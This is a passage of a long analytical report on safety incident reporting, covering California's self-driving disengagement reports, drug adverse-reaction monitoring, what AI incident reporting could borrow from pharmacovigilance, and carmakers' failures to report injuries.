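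Companies with good numbers publicized them. Waymo's *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017) called its falling rate a "marked improvement", and Waymo (2019) announced a rate of one disengagement per 11,017 miles. The blogger Brad Templeton ranked Waymo far ahead of the other companies in *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, but explained why the comparison was unreliable. For example, city streets with pedestrians are harder than highways, and companies give their test drivers different instructions about when to take over.

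The DMV says the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". This warning had little effect because the DMV published everything people needed to compare companies.

### How the worse system can rank first

Larch and Maple are imaginary companies that each test their cars for 120,000 miles. Larch's system fails once per 2,000 miles in the city and once per 40,000 on the highway. Maple's fails twice as often on both kinds of road, but Maple does most of its testing on highways.

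| | Larch | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| City failures | 40 | 20 |
| Highway miles | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Highway failures | 1 | 5 |
| Total failures | 41 | 25 |
| Miles per failure | 2,927 | 4,800 |

Maple ranks first even though its system is worse, a kind of reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. An analyst can correct for this by calculating how both companies would perform on the same mix of roads. If each drove 60,000 miles on each type of road, Larch would correctly rank first, averaging 3,810 miles per failure, twice Maple's 1,905.

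That calculation requires mileage for each type of road. Waymo's 2016 report listed 112 disengagements on streets and 12 on highways, but it broke down mileage only by car and month. It described the "vast majority" of the miles as surface-street driving, which is too vague to use.

Ranking companies this way also gives them a reason to change how they test. If Larch copied Maple's mix of roads, it would expect 12.5 failures and 9,600 miles per failure. Its published figure would more than triple with no change to its software, and its engineers would learn less about the streets where the system fails most. Larch could also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would reduce disengagements but make testing more dangerous.

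This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Waymo told the DMV that its goal in testing was to gather as much data as it safely could, not to minimize disengagements. That goal is sensible for developing a car, but a company that pursues it will look worse than one that avoids difficult roads.

### Waymo's simulator

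Waymo's cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, but the company reported only 124 disengagements for 2016. It considered most of the others routine. Its drivers took over whenever they had doubts, and sometimes just to make the ride smoother or help traffic flow.

Waymo replayed its drivers' takeovers in a simulator to decide which ones mattered. The software predicted what the car and everyone around it would have done if the driver had not intervened. Engineers could vary the timing, speeds and angles to see whether a slightly different situation would have been dangerous. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo reported a takeover only if the simulated car went on to do something unsafe.

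A good argument for this method is that counting every takeover would give the company with the most cautious drivers the worst record. The DMV had also said it adopted its definition so that companies would not report "each common or routine disengagement". But the method made the published count depend on software that Waymo had built and outsiders could not test. If there were 5,000 disengagements in total and Waymo wrongly dismissed 1% of the 4,876 it did not report, it would have left out about 49 that mattered, and the correct total would be about 40% higher than the published 124.

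Waymo's overall disengagement rate fell by 75% between the first two reports, from 0.8 to 0.2 per 1,000 miles. Nearly all of the fall came from failures that the cars detected themselves, such as a broken wire or a strange sensor reading, which dropped from 0.64 to 0.07. The rate at which drivers had to step in for safety fell by only 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13.

The simulations provide somewhat better evidence of progress. Waymo calculated that its cars would have hit something nine times in 2016 if the drivers had not intervened, compared with 13 times in the previous period, when the cars drove a third fewer miles. The rate of simulated collisions fell by about 54%, though the numbers are small. Bryant Walker Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, told IEEE Spectrum that he also wanted to know whether the cars could have dealt with their own failures, for example by pulling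 over. Knowing this would have helped show whether they were ready to drive with nobody inside.

### Apple's two failure rates

In an April 2017 letter, Apple asked the DMV to clarify what companies had to report because it worried that inconsistent reporting would lead to misleading press coverage (MacRumors, *Apple Asks California DMV to Make Changes to Autonomous Vehicle Testing Policies*, 2017).

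Apple's first report, for testing up to November 2018, got the kind of coverage Apple had feared. MacRumors' *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* (2019) gave its rate as 872 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or about one every 1.1 miles. Waymo's rate was 0.09 per 1,000 miles. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* quoted a letter in which Apple described its approach as "conservative", because its system could not yet handle all conditions.

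But Apple had changed its method in July 2018, when it began to flag "important disengagements", which it defined as those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. Consumer Watchdog reports 28 important disengagements in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The day after announcing Apple's last place, MacRumors published *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019).

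The two rates differ by a factor of about 1,700. The second covers only the months after July, but better software could not plausibly explain so large a gap. Because Apple gave both figures, readers could see how much the rate depended on the definition. A company that used the narrower count from the start would have appeared to perform far better, and readers could not have seen how much the definition mattered.

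Even the California DMV has been inconsistent about what its rule required. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". That contradicts both the definition and the DMV's original explanation of it. Companies could therefore count very differently and each believe it was complying.

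### Uber and Tesla said the rule did not apply

A company could avoid the ranking if its cars did not legally count as autonomous. Uber argued that it did not need a permit to test its self-driving cars in California. It lost and moved the tests to Arizona, according to Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements*. California therefore enforced its rule without getting Uber's data.

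Tesla's case was harder to settle. The company had a testing permit and reported 182 disengagements for 2016, but for 2018 it reported no autonomous miles. It was developing its "Full Self-Driving" software as driver assistance, which ordinary customers could use without Tesla filing disengagement reports. From late 2019 the DMV pressed the company about what the software could do. According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla's lawyers replied that it did not make cars autonomous, while Elon Musk was telling investors it would turn them into robotaxis. In a December 2020 letter quoted by The Deep Dive, Tesla said even the final release of its city-driving feature would remain at Level 2.

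In January 2022, the California DMV reconsidered how it regulated Tesla's public self-driving test. According to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022), if the DMV had classified the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose all crashes on public roads, including those under manual control. The agency later acted against Tesla's advertising instead. Its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* says the company's claims were false because the cars could not, and still cannot, operate as autonomous vehicles.

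That finding supports Tesla's legal argument, though it condemns the marketing. The rule did not cover systems that need a driver's constant attention. Coverage depended on who was responsible for the driving, not on how much the software did or how many people used it. As a result, a small company testing three cars had to publish its failures, while there was no comparable record for Tesla's much larger customer fleet.

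### What the reports were good for

The disengagement reports were more useful for studying why automation fails than for comparing how often it fails. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used them to develop an initial classification of the causes of disengagements, as a first step toward understanding the crash risks of automated vehicles. Researchers can use such a classification to choose what to test next without having to rank the cars.

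Waymo's 2016 filing attributed the largest group of disengagements, 51, to "software discrepancy", a category so broad that an outsider can learn little from it. It attributed 30 to unwanted maneuvers, 20 to perception errors, 10 to other people's reckless behavior, 6 to wrong predictions about what others would do, and 1 to weather.

Researchers have also used California's separate crash reports. A study in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, cited by the California State Assembly, found that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. This gives regulators a reason to examine how these cars brake, regardless of the true crash rate.

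The DMV said it dropped the disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Its enforcement record is consistent with that view. The Assembly's paper counts only two actions against companies, and both followed crashes. One was against Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. Tiny rounding errors had caused the software's check on whether it had the car's location to give the wrong result, and the automation shut off less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. This was a serious disengagement in the ordinary sense of the word, but it would have added only one to Pony.ai's annual total, so the details of the case were far more informative than the disengagement rate.

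Publishing flawed data is still defensible. Consumer Watchdog used the reports to draw attention to companies whose cars needed constant help, and to show which companies had stopped testing. The filings also gave outsiders the evidence they needed to criticize the ranking, including Waymo's use of simulation and Apple's two counts. If California had kept the filings secret, companies could have advertised their best figures with no official record to check them against. These reasons support publishing the mileage, methods and individual events, but they don't justify reducing them to one number.

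### What replaced them in 2026

California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. Companies had argued that disengagement reports made them spend time on routine events, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, and asked to report system failures instead. The DMV agreed, but it also added other reports and extended most of them to commercial fleets. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the rules for testing, and the California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8* those for commercial service:

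| Report | What a company must report | Test vehicles | Commercial vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably | Monthly, if there is a test driver | Quarterly, for Level 3 |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stopped in an active traffic lane, and a person had to retrieve it or drive it | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | The car braked at over 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, losing at least 7 mph, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Monthly | Not required |
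| Mileage | Miles driven by each car in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crash | Any crash that meets the federal criteria | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |

Companies must also file when they have nothing to report, which the federal crash-reporting order no longer requires. The crash reports will continue even if the federal government cancels that order.

Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists its new powers under the revised rules: it can also reduce the size of a fleet, restrict where and when it operates, or put drivers back in the cars. A regulator that can also impose milder penalties is more likely to act on a pattern of minor failures.

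### Do the new rules close the gaps?

The rules address Waymo's old method by requiring companies to report every system failure that leads a test driver to take over, "irrespective of the results of simulations". But companies still have to decide whether there was a failure. If a car with working sensors misjudges a cyclist and the driver takes over, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. About two-thirds of Waymo's reported disengagements in 2016 were takeovers by drivers, not failures that the car had detected. The new count could leave out many such takeovers if the DMV lets companies read "malfunction" narrowly.

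Tesla's argument would be somewhat harder to make now, because the definition of an autonomous vehicle includes one "designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above, and the DMV can consider demonstrations and news reports when it classifies a system. The rules could therefore cover a prototype that still needs supervision. They may still not cover a company that says its finished product will always need an attentive driver.

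Immobilization reports should fill a large gap, because the DMV had been learning about stranded cars from social media and the news. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Yet many of those stops might not count under the new definition, which covers only stops where a person has to retrieve or drive the car. While the DMV was drafting the rules, the city's transportation agency, SFMTA (2025), warned that a car could wait half an hour for remote advice and then drive on without its company reporting anything. It also objected that companies would decide which lanes were "active".

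The braking rule misses much of the city too. SFMTA pointed out that San Francisco has had more automated driving than anywhere else in California, but has almost no roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The reports are also difficult to interpret, because a sudden stop can mean either that the car failed to anticipate a hazard or that it responded well to one nobody could have foreseen. If the public ranked companies by hard braking, engineers would have a reason to make their cars brake more gently, even when a hard stop is needed.

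Another new source of data depends on the companies' cooperation. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when an automated car breaks a traffic law. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to a company representative, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. According to the Assembly's paper, the rules set no penalty for the violation itself and police have no clear way to check whether the DMV received the notice.

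The rules may also change again. The Teamsters union has promised to challenge them in court, and state and federal politicians have said they will try to overturn them, according to Inside Global Tech.

Even if they survive, they will not solve the problem of Larch and Maple. Companies testing with drivers must give the coordinates of each system failure to within about 11 meters, so the DMV could see that 40 of Larch's 41 failures happened in the city. But the companies have to report only total miles for each car. SFMTA had asked for mileage by county and large city, with highways counted separately, but the DMV did not adopt this. An analyst who divided each company's miles by its failures would still rank Maple first.

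## Can incomplete reports reveal a hazard? Drug safety monitoring

Drug regulators look for hazards in reports that cover only a small share of the harm drugs cause and, unlike California's disengagement filings, don't include how much each drug is used. Their experience suggests that incomplete reports can reveal a rare or unusual reaction. They are poor at revealing that a drug makes a common problem, such as heart attacks, more frequent, and they can't show how often any reaction happens.

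### Who has to report

In the United States, a doctor who suspects that a drug has injured a patient can usually choose whether to report it. She can contact the manufacturer or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. FDA requires manufacturers to pass on the reports they receive from doctors.

About 95% of the reports in FDA's drug database have come through manufacturers and only 5% directly from clinicians and patients, according to slides from the agency. Manufacturers have a legal duty to report, but many of their reports began with someone who chose to contact the company. Cases that people keep to themselves go unreported despite that duty.

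In the UK, clinicians and patients can report suspected reactions to medicines through the Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The General Medical Council's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* says doctors "must" use the scheme to report serious suspected reactions and any suspected reaction to a medicine marked with a black triangle, which means that regulators are monitoring it more closely. This professional duty is stronger than an invitation to report but weaker than a statutory requirement.

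The deadlines for manufacturers come from eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the US federal rule, and MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance following agreement of the Windsor Framework*:

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Mostly voluntary | Professional duty for serious reactions and black-triangle medicines |
| Patients | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Manufacturers: serious reactions | 15 calendar days if the reaction is also unexpected | 15 days |
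| Manufacturers: other reactions | Every quarter for three years after approval, then every year | 90 days for non-serious reactions |

Under the US rule, a reaction is serious if it causes death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or puts the patient's life at immediate risk. Other important events can also count as serious if doctors judge them to be. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version.

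### One report, from the clinic to the label

An imaginary arthritis drug is in its second year on the US market. Its label warns that it can raise liver enzymes, a mild sign of liver strain. A man who started taking it three weeks ago turns yellow and goes into hospital with a failing liver. His doctor stops the drug, and he recovers. On June 1 the doctor phones the manufacturer.

The reaction is serious because the man went to hospital, and unexpected because liver failure is much worse than raised enzymes. The company therefore has until June 16 to send FDA a report. It must do so even if it doesn't believe the drug was responsible, but under the rule, filing a report need not amount to an admission. Representative Moran's AI bill would protect companies more by keeping the report itself out of court.

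The report identifies the man by a code and gives his age, sex and weight, the dose, the dates of treatment, his test results and his other medicines. It includes the lot number, which could show whether one bad batch was to blame. It also has fields for whether the reaction faded when he stopped taking the drug and whether it came back if he started again, which help show whether the drug caused it. The company must investigate and send any new information within 15 days of receiving it.

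FDA adds the report to its Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it launched in March 2026 to replace several older databases. FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year on products ranging from vaccines to pet food. The new system publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter.

One case of liver failure could easily be a coincidence. After 20 cases, analysts check for duplicates, read the case histories and look for other explanations, such as heavy drinking. They may ask the company for more data or look for evidence in medical records. If the evidence supports a link to the drug, the agency can have the label changed to warn of liver failure and tell doctors to test patients' blood. FDA's *MedWatch, Your Report Can Make a Difference* also lists stronger measures, including restrictions on use and, rarely, removal from the market.

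The new label also changes what the company must report quickly. Liver failure is now an expected reaction, so the next case can wait for the quarterly or annual report. This keeps the 15-day reports focused on unexpected reactions, but if a known reaction becomes more common, the agency may learn of the increase later.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Nobody can read millions of reports looking for patterns, so regulators use statistics to decide which ones deserve attention. One of the simplest is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares how large a share of one drug's reports concern a particular reaction with the share for all other drugs. Here are some made-up numbers for the arthritis drug:

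| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 49,900 | 50,000 |

The formula is:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Liver failure makes up 20 of the drug's 1,000 reports, or 2%, compared with 100 of the 50,000 reports for all other drugs, or 0.2%. The ratio of these shares is 10. A common screening rule flags a drug and reaction when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports of that reaction with the drug, and a statistical test suggests that the difference is more than chance. The arthritis drug would easily qualify for a closer look.

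Now suppose the drug also causes an itchy rash, and 1,000 patients report it. Liver failure is now 20 reports out of 2,000, or 1%, and the ratio falls to 5. The drug is just as dangerous to the liver as before, and the ratio fell only because the rash reports raised the total.

For the same reason, a ratio of 10 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. The table doesn't show how many people took the drug, and the ratio would be 10 whatever that number was. If doctors reported one case in 20, the 20 reports would represent 400 cases. Among 10,000 patients, that would be 4%, and the drug would probably be withdrawn. Among a million, it would be 0.04%, which might be acceptable for a medicine that helps people who have few alternatives.

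The ratio can still be useful when many reactions go unreported. If doctors reported only 6% of all reactions to all drugs, the four numbers in the table would shrink by the same proportion and the ratio would stay the same. It would also stay the same if doctors reported every reaction to the new drug twice as readily as reactions to older ones, because a and b would both double. But the ratio becomes unreliable when people become more or less likely to report one particular reaction to one particular drug.

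### When a drug is in the news

A newspaper story about liver failure could have that effect. If it prompted doctors to report 40 old cases that they had not reported before, a would rise from 20 to 60 and the ratio from 10 to about 29, even though no more patients had fallen ill.

Publicity about a different drug can hide the problem. Suppose lawyers advertise for people whose livers failed after taking a diabetes drug, and 900 reports arrive. Liver failure reports for all drugs except the arthritis drug rise from 100 to 1,000. The arthritis drug's ratio drops to about 1, so a screening program would no longer flag it. Pharmacologists call this masking. If analysts notice it, they can recover the signal by leaving the diabetes drug out of the comparison.

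FDA lists media attention, class-action lawsuits and a drug's time on the market among the factors that affect reporting. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes several of these patterns. After a warning, reports of the newly identified reaction increase, and reports for similar drugs can increase too. Reports also tend to rise soon after a drug goes on sale and then decline, which might make the drug appear to be getting safer.

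In an extreme case from New Zealand, the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, moved production to another country in 2007 and changed the inactive ingredients but not the hormone. The national monitoring center had received 14 reports of reactions to the drug in about 30 years, then received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the switch. Reports rose after television coverage, especially reports of symptoms the coverage had mentioned. Some patients may well have had trouble with the new tablets, but the size of the increase is very weak evidence of how many.

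Even careful doctors find it hard to judge whether a drug caused harm in an individual case. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug, in which the investigators didn't know which patients were taking the drug and which a placebo. They attributed five deaths to the treatment, but three of those patients had been on the placebo.

### How many reactions go unreported?

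The best-known estimate of how many adverse drug reactions go unreported comes from Hazell and Shakir's review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). They collected studies in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions and could then check how many had reached the ordinary reporting system. According to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, they found 43 estimates in 37 studies from 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

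The 94% figure can't reliably correct the count, because the rate for this drug and this reaction may be different. Twenty reports would represent about 333 cases if 94% of cases went unreported, but 111 at 82% and 1,000 at 98%. A regulator who doesn't know which rate applies can conclude only that the true number is much higher than 20.

Many of the unreported reactions in these percentages were mild or well known, and often nobody was legally required to report them. A regulator loses very little by missing another case of nausea from an old antibiotic.

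But serious cases go unreported too. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites under-reporting of up to 96% for toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Swiss law requires doctors to report serious reactions, but over an eight-year period they reported only 5% of hospital admissions caused by drug reactions and 12% of the deaths that followed in hospital, according to research cited in *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists* (Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler, 2026).

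*Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* compared two German sources, 2,022 voluntary reports from 2017 and a study that systematically looked for reactions among emergency patients. Largely the same drugs were under suspicion in both. So a small and unrepresentative set of reports can still point to many of the same drugs as a systematic search, at least for reactions bad enough to send people to an emergency department. Both methods could have missed some hazards, because both depended on a doctor first suspecting a drug.

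### Do clinicians report more when the law requires it?

Since December 16, 2019, Canadian hospitals have had to report serious drug reactions within 30 days of documenting them, which allows a useful comparison of reporting before and after the rule. The rule is part of Vanessa's Law, named after Vanessa Young, whose death in 2000 exposed gaps in the country's drug safety policies.

Health Canada's *Evaluation of the Pharmaceutical Drugs Program* (2024) gives the number of serious reactions that hospitals reported:

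| Year | Reports from hospitals |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 716 |
| 2019 | 850 |
| 2020 | 4,970 |
| 2021 | 4,573 |
| 2022 | 3,884 |

Reports rose almost sixfold in the first full year, which is strong evidence that the duty had an effect. They then fell for two years, even though the agency had run webinars and carried out hundreds of outreach activities. The pandemic arrived three months after the rule and may have reduced reporting.

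The increase was also uneven. From 2020 to 2022, five hospitals in the Quebec City group sent 1,713 reports, while four in a large Toronto network sent 38. Differences between their patients could hardly explain a gap that wide. NBHC's *Analysis finds nearly 50% of hospitals across Canada failed to report* (2023) summarizes a news investigation into the hospitals that had sent nothing. Comparing Canadian cities by their reports would mostly measure which hospitals had organized themselves to comply.

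*Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* (Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the records of 500 randomly chosen patients from 2018 to 2021 at one Quebec heart and lung hospital. The review found 302 serious events and no sign that anyone had reported any of them, before or after the law took effect. The hospital's own registry showed 76 reports in the two years after the law took effect, or 0.24% of about 32,000 hospital stays.

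This is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers counted almost any harmful event in a patient who had taken medicine, and very sick heart patients have many such events that no drug caused. The sample was also too small to test whether the law had worked. If 302 serious events in 500 patients was typical of the hospital, its 76 reports covered about 0.4% of its serious events. At that rate, the researchers would have expected less than one report among the 162 events they found for 2020 and 2021, so they would probably have seen none even if reporting had risen from zero.

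Reports can also be missing because Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (2019) exempts hospitals from reporting a reaction when they lack certain required details about it. This spares staff from searching for information they can't get, but hospitals with poor records have to report less.

It is harder to tell whether the extra reports made anyone safer. Health Canada made about 15 safety recommendations a year. The national reporting program was the primary source for 10% of them, and hospital reports were the primary source for 0.5%. Other sources included foreign regulators, the medical literature and drug companies. A sixfold increase in reports produced very few new leads, though hospital reports may also have helped to confirm problems that others had noticed first, which the percentages don't count.

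European surveys suggest that many clinicians don't know what the law requires. Strobel and colleagues surveyed 1,108 Swiss doctors and pharmacists and found that 48% had never reported a drug reaction. About a third didn't recall learning about the legal duty to report in their training. Only a quarter had legal worries, but 43% thought reporting took too long. The typical respondent would spend at most ten minutes on a report, and a standard Swiss report takes at least about that long.

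Finland has no such duty. Sandberg, Salminen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 132 health workers there for *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*. They found that 42% had never reported a reaction and 40% wrongly believed that the law required them to. The two surveys used volunteers and different mixes of professions, so the small gap between 48% and 42% is not meaningful. Finland's Nordic neighbors offer little evidence for legal duties either. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates of 75% to 99% under-reporting in those countries over three decades.

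The most common reason Finnish respondents gave for not reporting a reaction was that it was already known. Skipping known reactions is a fairly sensible way to save effort when the goal is to find new hazards. Doctors more often said that they lacked time, and 15 of the 20 who took part wanted software that would create the report from the patient's record. *Developing and implementing a new health information technology innovation* describes ActionADE, a similar program tried in British Columbia hospitals, which lets clinicians record a reaction in the software they already use for care. The program shares the warning with others who treat the patient and can send serious cases to Health Canada automatically. This makes the report useful to the doctor who files it, which a separate government form rarely is.

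More reports don't necessarily mean more information. *Trends in adverse drug reaction reporting in eight selected countries* (2025) found that reporting grew between 2012 and 2022 in every country studied except Belgium. Consumers drove much of the growth, and in most of these countries the share of reports that were serious declined. Patients can notice things that doctors miss, but regulators have to find the serious cases among many more reports.

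### A hazard that reports caught, and one they missed

In August 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in infants. By early July 1999, they had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and can cause a blockage. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

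Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and officials calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by chance in the week after a dose, so 15 reports was not in itself unusual. But nobody expected the reports to include every case, so the true number was probably higher. The cases also clustered suspiciously soon after vaccination, and officials already had the condition in mind because a few cases had turned up in trials. Officials recommended suspending the vaccine that month. Studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants then confirmed the danger, later estimated at around one extra case per 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October.

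The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks but stayed on the market for more than five years. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose 70-year-old patient had one would suspect the patient's age, smoking and blood pressure long before the painkiller, and would see nothing to report. The reporting ratio can't detect a hazard when doctors don't report the cases.

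Only randomized trials exposed rofecoxib's heart risk. In 2000, one trial found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with an older painkiller, but the manufacturer argued that the older drug might protect the heart. In 2004, a trial comparing rofecoxib with a placebo settled the question. Of 1,287 people taking rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. The company withdrew the drug that September, after millions of people had taken it.

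Individual reports have nevertheless strongly influenced regulators. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the supporting evidence for 72% of the withdrawals they studied. We can't tell from this figure how many dangerous drugs stayed on sale because their harm looked like ordinary illness, or how many good ones were withdrawn because patients happened to fall ill while taking them.

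### Sentinel adds the missing patients

In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build a system that would search for harm without waiting for reports. The agency began a pilot in 2009 and launched the full Sentinel System in 2016. It uses insurance claims and other health records covering many millions of people.

The insurers and health systems keep their own records but store them in a common format. To study the arthritis drug, FDA would send each of them the same program. The program would find everyone who had started taking the drug, count how many later went to hospital with liver failure, and do the same for similar patients who had started an older drug. They would run it and send back mostly totals, so the agency wouldn't need a central database of named patients.

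Suppose the results showed 30 cases of liver failure among 100,000 people who took the new drug for a year and 10 among 100,000 who took the old one. The new drug would have about two extra cases per 10,000 patients a year. A doctor can weigh that against the drug's benefits, which she can't do with a reporting ratio of 10. The comparison also works even if no doctor suspected the drug, as long as they recorded the diagnoses.

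Sentinel's pilot helped to ease concern about the blood thinner dabigatran. FDA approved the drug in 2010 and soon received many reports of serious bleeding. All blood thinners cause bleeding, but doctors had used warfarin, the standard drug, for more than half a century and had little reason to report another case. The reports suggested that dabigatran was the riskier drug, but when the agency searched the pilot's records, it found that new users of warfarin bled in the gut or skull at 1.8 to 2.6 times the rate of new users of dabigatran.

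That first analysis did little to adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of Medicare patients had more mixed results, with fewer strokes, brain bleeds and deaths on dabigatran but more bleeding in the gut. Health records show which drugs patients took and what happened to them afterwards, but doctors don't choose drugs at random, so comparisons that don't account for differences between patients can also mislead.

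The pilot also found a risk that a large trial had missed. RotaTeq, a successor to RotaShield, had shown no apparent increase in intussusception in a trial of about 70,000 infants. Records covering more than a million doses showed about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. At that rate, we would expect only about half an extra case among the 35,000 infants vaccinated in the trial. The FDA changed the label in 2013.

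Sentinel has gaps too. Insurance records miss medicines bought without a prescription, and a billing code may not show how ill somebody was. Most searches also begin only after somebody suspects a particular harm, such as liver failure, and spontaneous reports are still one of the best sources of such suspicions.

### What AI reporting could borrow

A drug report names a product, and usually a dose and a lot number. But someone harmed by an AI system may not even know that one was involved, as the disconnection example showed. A developer can also update a model overnight, whereas a pill stays the same after it leaves the factory. If reports don't record the model's version, a regulator could easily confuse a faulty model with its repaired successor.

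Suspected failures are often easier to retest in AI than in medicine. If the company has kept the scanned letter, the instructions and both versions of the model, an engineer can run the same letter through the old and new versions hundreds of times. A doctor can rarely give a patient a dangerous drug again to check whether it causes liver failure a second time.

Drugs and AI differ most in the records of who used a product and what happened to them. Pharmacies and insurers record prescriptions, and hospitals record illnesses whether or not anyone blames a drug. A chatbot developer's logs usually end with the conversation, and a hospital may record an overdose without recording that the patient had asked a chatbot about the dose. A Sentinel for AI would have to create the links between use and outcomes that health insurers already had when FDA approached them.

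The proportional reporting ratio would be easier to copy, since it doesn't require usage data. If missed attachments made up 8% of complaints about one version of a model and 1% of those about other models, somebody should check how that version reads attachments such as scanned letters. This would require reports to name the version and companies to sort complaints into the same categories. AI has no agreed equivalent of the international dictionary that medicine uses to classify reactions.

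## How companies evade reporting duties, and what deters them

Information can go unreported even when everyone follows the rules, for example when a car sends its maker no crash data or a company chooses which human takeovers to count. Companies have also failed to report things the rules plainly covered. They have left out events, reported late, omitted the worst facts, or filed reports where outsiders could not see them. Regulators have often proved that reports were missing, but much less often that a company meant to mislead them.

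### Leaving events out of the count

The older early warning rules for ordinary cars require large carmakers to file quarterly reports on incidents involving death or injury, with totals for complaints and warranty claims, according to NHTSA's 2014 settlement with Honda.

Between July 2003 and June 2014, Honda reported 1,114 cases of death or injury to NHTSA (Americus Times-Recorder, *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*) and failed to report another 1,729 (Nawaguna, 2015), so the agency saw about 39% of the total. Eight of the unreported cases involved ruptures of Takata air bags, a defect that led to enormous recalls.

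Honda blamed its incomplete reports on data entry errors, programming errors and a misreading of the rules, according to Becker Law's *Honda Fined $70 Million for Failing to Report Injuries & Deaths*. Those mistakes may explain how the problem began, and nobody proved that Honda set out to hide the cases. But Young reports that Honda admitted knowing about the problem in 2011 and did not comply until late 2014.

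In October 2014 the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, publicly accused Honda of not reporting every claim, according to WVPE. Honda admitted the failure in November, after an outside audit. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) then announced two penalties of $35 million each, one for unreported deaths and injuries and one for unreported warranty claims and similar data. Honda also had to train its staff, pay for two more audits and give NHTSA the missing cases so the agency could check them for defects.

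Fiat Chrysler paid $70 million for similar failures that December. NHTSA had noticed discrepancies in the company's reports in July, and in September the company said it had found significant under-reporting. NHTSA (2015) described coding problems that kept the company's system from recognizing reportable information. The system also failed to account for changes in brand names, according to Fox Business' *Fiat Chrysler Slapped with $70 Million Fine*. NHTSA did not accuse the company of withholding anything on purpose.

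The two carmakers therefore paid the same amount, although one had known about its problem for three years and the other apparently had not. Fiat Chrysler was already in trouble for mishandling recalls, which may have raised its penalty. Still, equal fines give a company little reason to come forward quickly once it discovers a mistake.

A medical device company can report an event and still make it hard to find. In its report to the FDA, the company must classify the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. FDA staff review every report filed as a death, but not every report filed as a malfunction. Lalani, Kunwar and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death*, searched the written accounts for words suggesting that a patient had died, then read a sample to see how often that was true.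 They estimated that about 31,500 reports of deaths up to April 2020 were in other categories or had no category.

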